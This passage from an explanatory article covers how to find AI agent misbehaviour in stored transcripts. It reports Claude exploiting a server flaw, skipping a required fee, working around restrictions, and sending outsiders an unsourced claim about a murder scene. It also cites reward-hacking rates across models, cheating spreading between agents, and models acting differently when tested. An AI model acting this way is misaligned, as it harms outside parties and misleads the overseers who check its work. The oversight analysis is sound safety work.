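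Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this and other cases and says they had minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a university's server. In another, it got data from a state agency without paying the required fee.

Most of the cases came from a review of stored transcripts that began in July and was still under way in October. Reviewers started with cybersecurity tests, then added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and looked for serious incidents before minor ones. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't calculate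 a failure rate.

Starting with the most serious cases was sensible, but it probably delayed the discovery of the tip. Keeping old transcripts was essential, because a company that erased its records after 60 days, as the IRS normally does with recordings, could have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it.

Even listing the runs that need checking is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The scan found three, but it missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff noticed those runs in August while preparing transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident dating from January.

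Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If Claude had wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check.

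### How reviewers could have found the tip sooner

Random sampling would almost certainly have missed the tip, because a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including any single run.

Grouping runs by what the AI agent did would have helped far more. A submitted form shows up in the log of tool calls or web traffic. If the agent submitted a form to an outside website in 500 of 100,000 runs, reviewers could read all 500 in about 83 hours, at ten minutes each.

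They would also have needed the right question. If the company had turned the model's instructions into a scorecard, the tip could have passed every item, since the model had not logged in, bought anything or destroyed anything. Two broader items would have caught it:

- Did the AI agent send anything to a person or organisation outside the test?
- Did it present something as fact without any source for it?

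A reviewer could have answered both questions from the transcript, because the model claimed to have seen someone near a murder scene. Other cases need a different question. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Software could search the records for a refused request followed by a successful attempt to get the same data another way.

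### Cheating rates from under 1% to over 60%

A company also needs to know how often its chosen model misbehaves, and the rate varies greatly between models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the AI agent should have respected. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant.

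The table shows some of the rates. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal's report. The last column shows how many randomly chosen runs a reviewer would have to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of cheating, assuming that the runs are independent and that the reviewer recognises every cheat.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs to read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 |
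| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 271 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 |

A company that swaps one model for another therefore can't assume that its old failure rate still applies, even if both models come from the same developer. The averages also don't show where the cheating occurs. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 4%, but a company whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

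Runs are not independent when AI agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Suppose that in 1% of teams every AI agent cheats, and in the rest none do. A reviewer who reads one run from each of 300 teams has a 95% chance of finding a cheat. If the 300 runs come from only three teams, the chance is 3%. Reviewers should therefore spread a sample across as many teams as possible.

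Marking a cheat as wrong did little to prevent further cheating. Of the AI agents that saw a teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. A contact centre might circulate a bad call so that staff learn from it, but when AI agents read a shared record, removing the bad example from that record may be safer.

### What carries over and what needs replacing

Random sampling works for any kind of job if the list of runs is complete. Anthropic's first scan missed some runs, and a sample drawn from the same list could not have included them. A company can check its list against an independent source, such as network logs or the model supplier's bills.

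Reference labels also work for these agents, and public bodies already use them to check automated reviewers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search long runs for cheating. The institute tested the model on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much the model misses. It still treats its published rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported. That removes false alarms but doesn't reveal cheating in the runs that the software cleared.

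Reading those runs is slow, and people can miss a cheat in a long technical log. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into programming and other command-line tasks. Software can then detect whether an AI agent took one, so no human or machine reviewer has to judge the run. A company could use such runs to test its own judge, but the results would show only how well the judge detects the planted kinds of cheating.

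Calibration sessions may work better here than for phone manner. Two of the experts in the study by Lù and colleagues gave the same verdict on success in 89.3% of the runs they both labelled, a kappa of roughly 0.8 if they passed similar numbers of runs. It is harder to judge whether an AI agent acted within its permission. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The police tip broke no explicit rule about forms, so reviewers would have to agree on whether contacting the police was within the scope of a made-up task on a random web page.

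The fixed scorecard needs replacing because no single form can define success for a programming job, a web search and a spreadsheet. Whoever orders the job could write down beforehand what the result should be, what the AI agent may change and whom it may contact. Reviewers can then score the run against that description and answer a few questions that apply to every job, such as whether the final summary matches the system record.

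Review after the event also comes too late for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that blocks certain actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The software looks for attempts to break out of a test and for unexpected internet access. The police tip was neither, since the job involved visiting web pages. In October Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Its new tools blocked every case in the October report, according to Rijo, but the company already knew about those cases.

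Blocking can also interrupt long jobs that contain nothing wrong. If a check stops one harmless action in 1,000 and examines all 2,000 tool calls in a job, it will interrupt 86% of harmless jobs. If it examines only the 20 calls that delete files, spend money or contact outsiders, it will interrupt about 2%.
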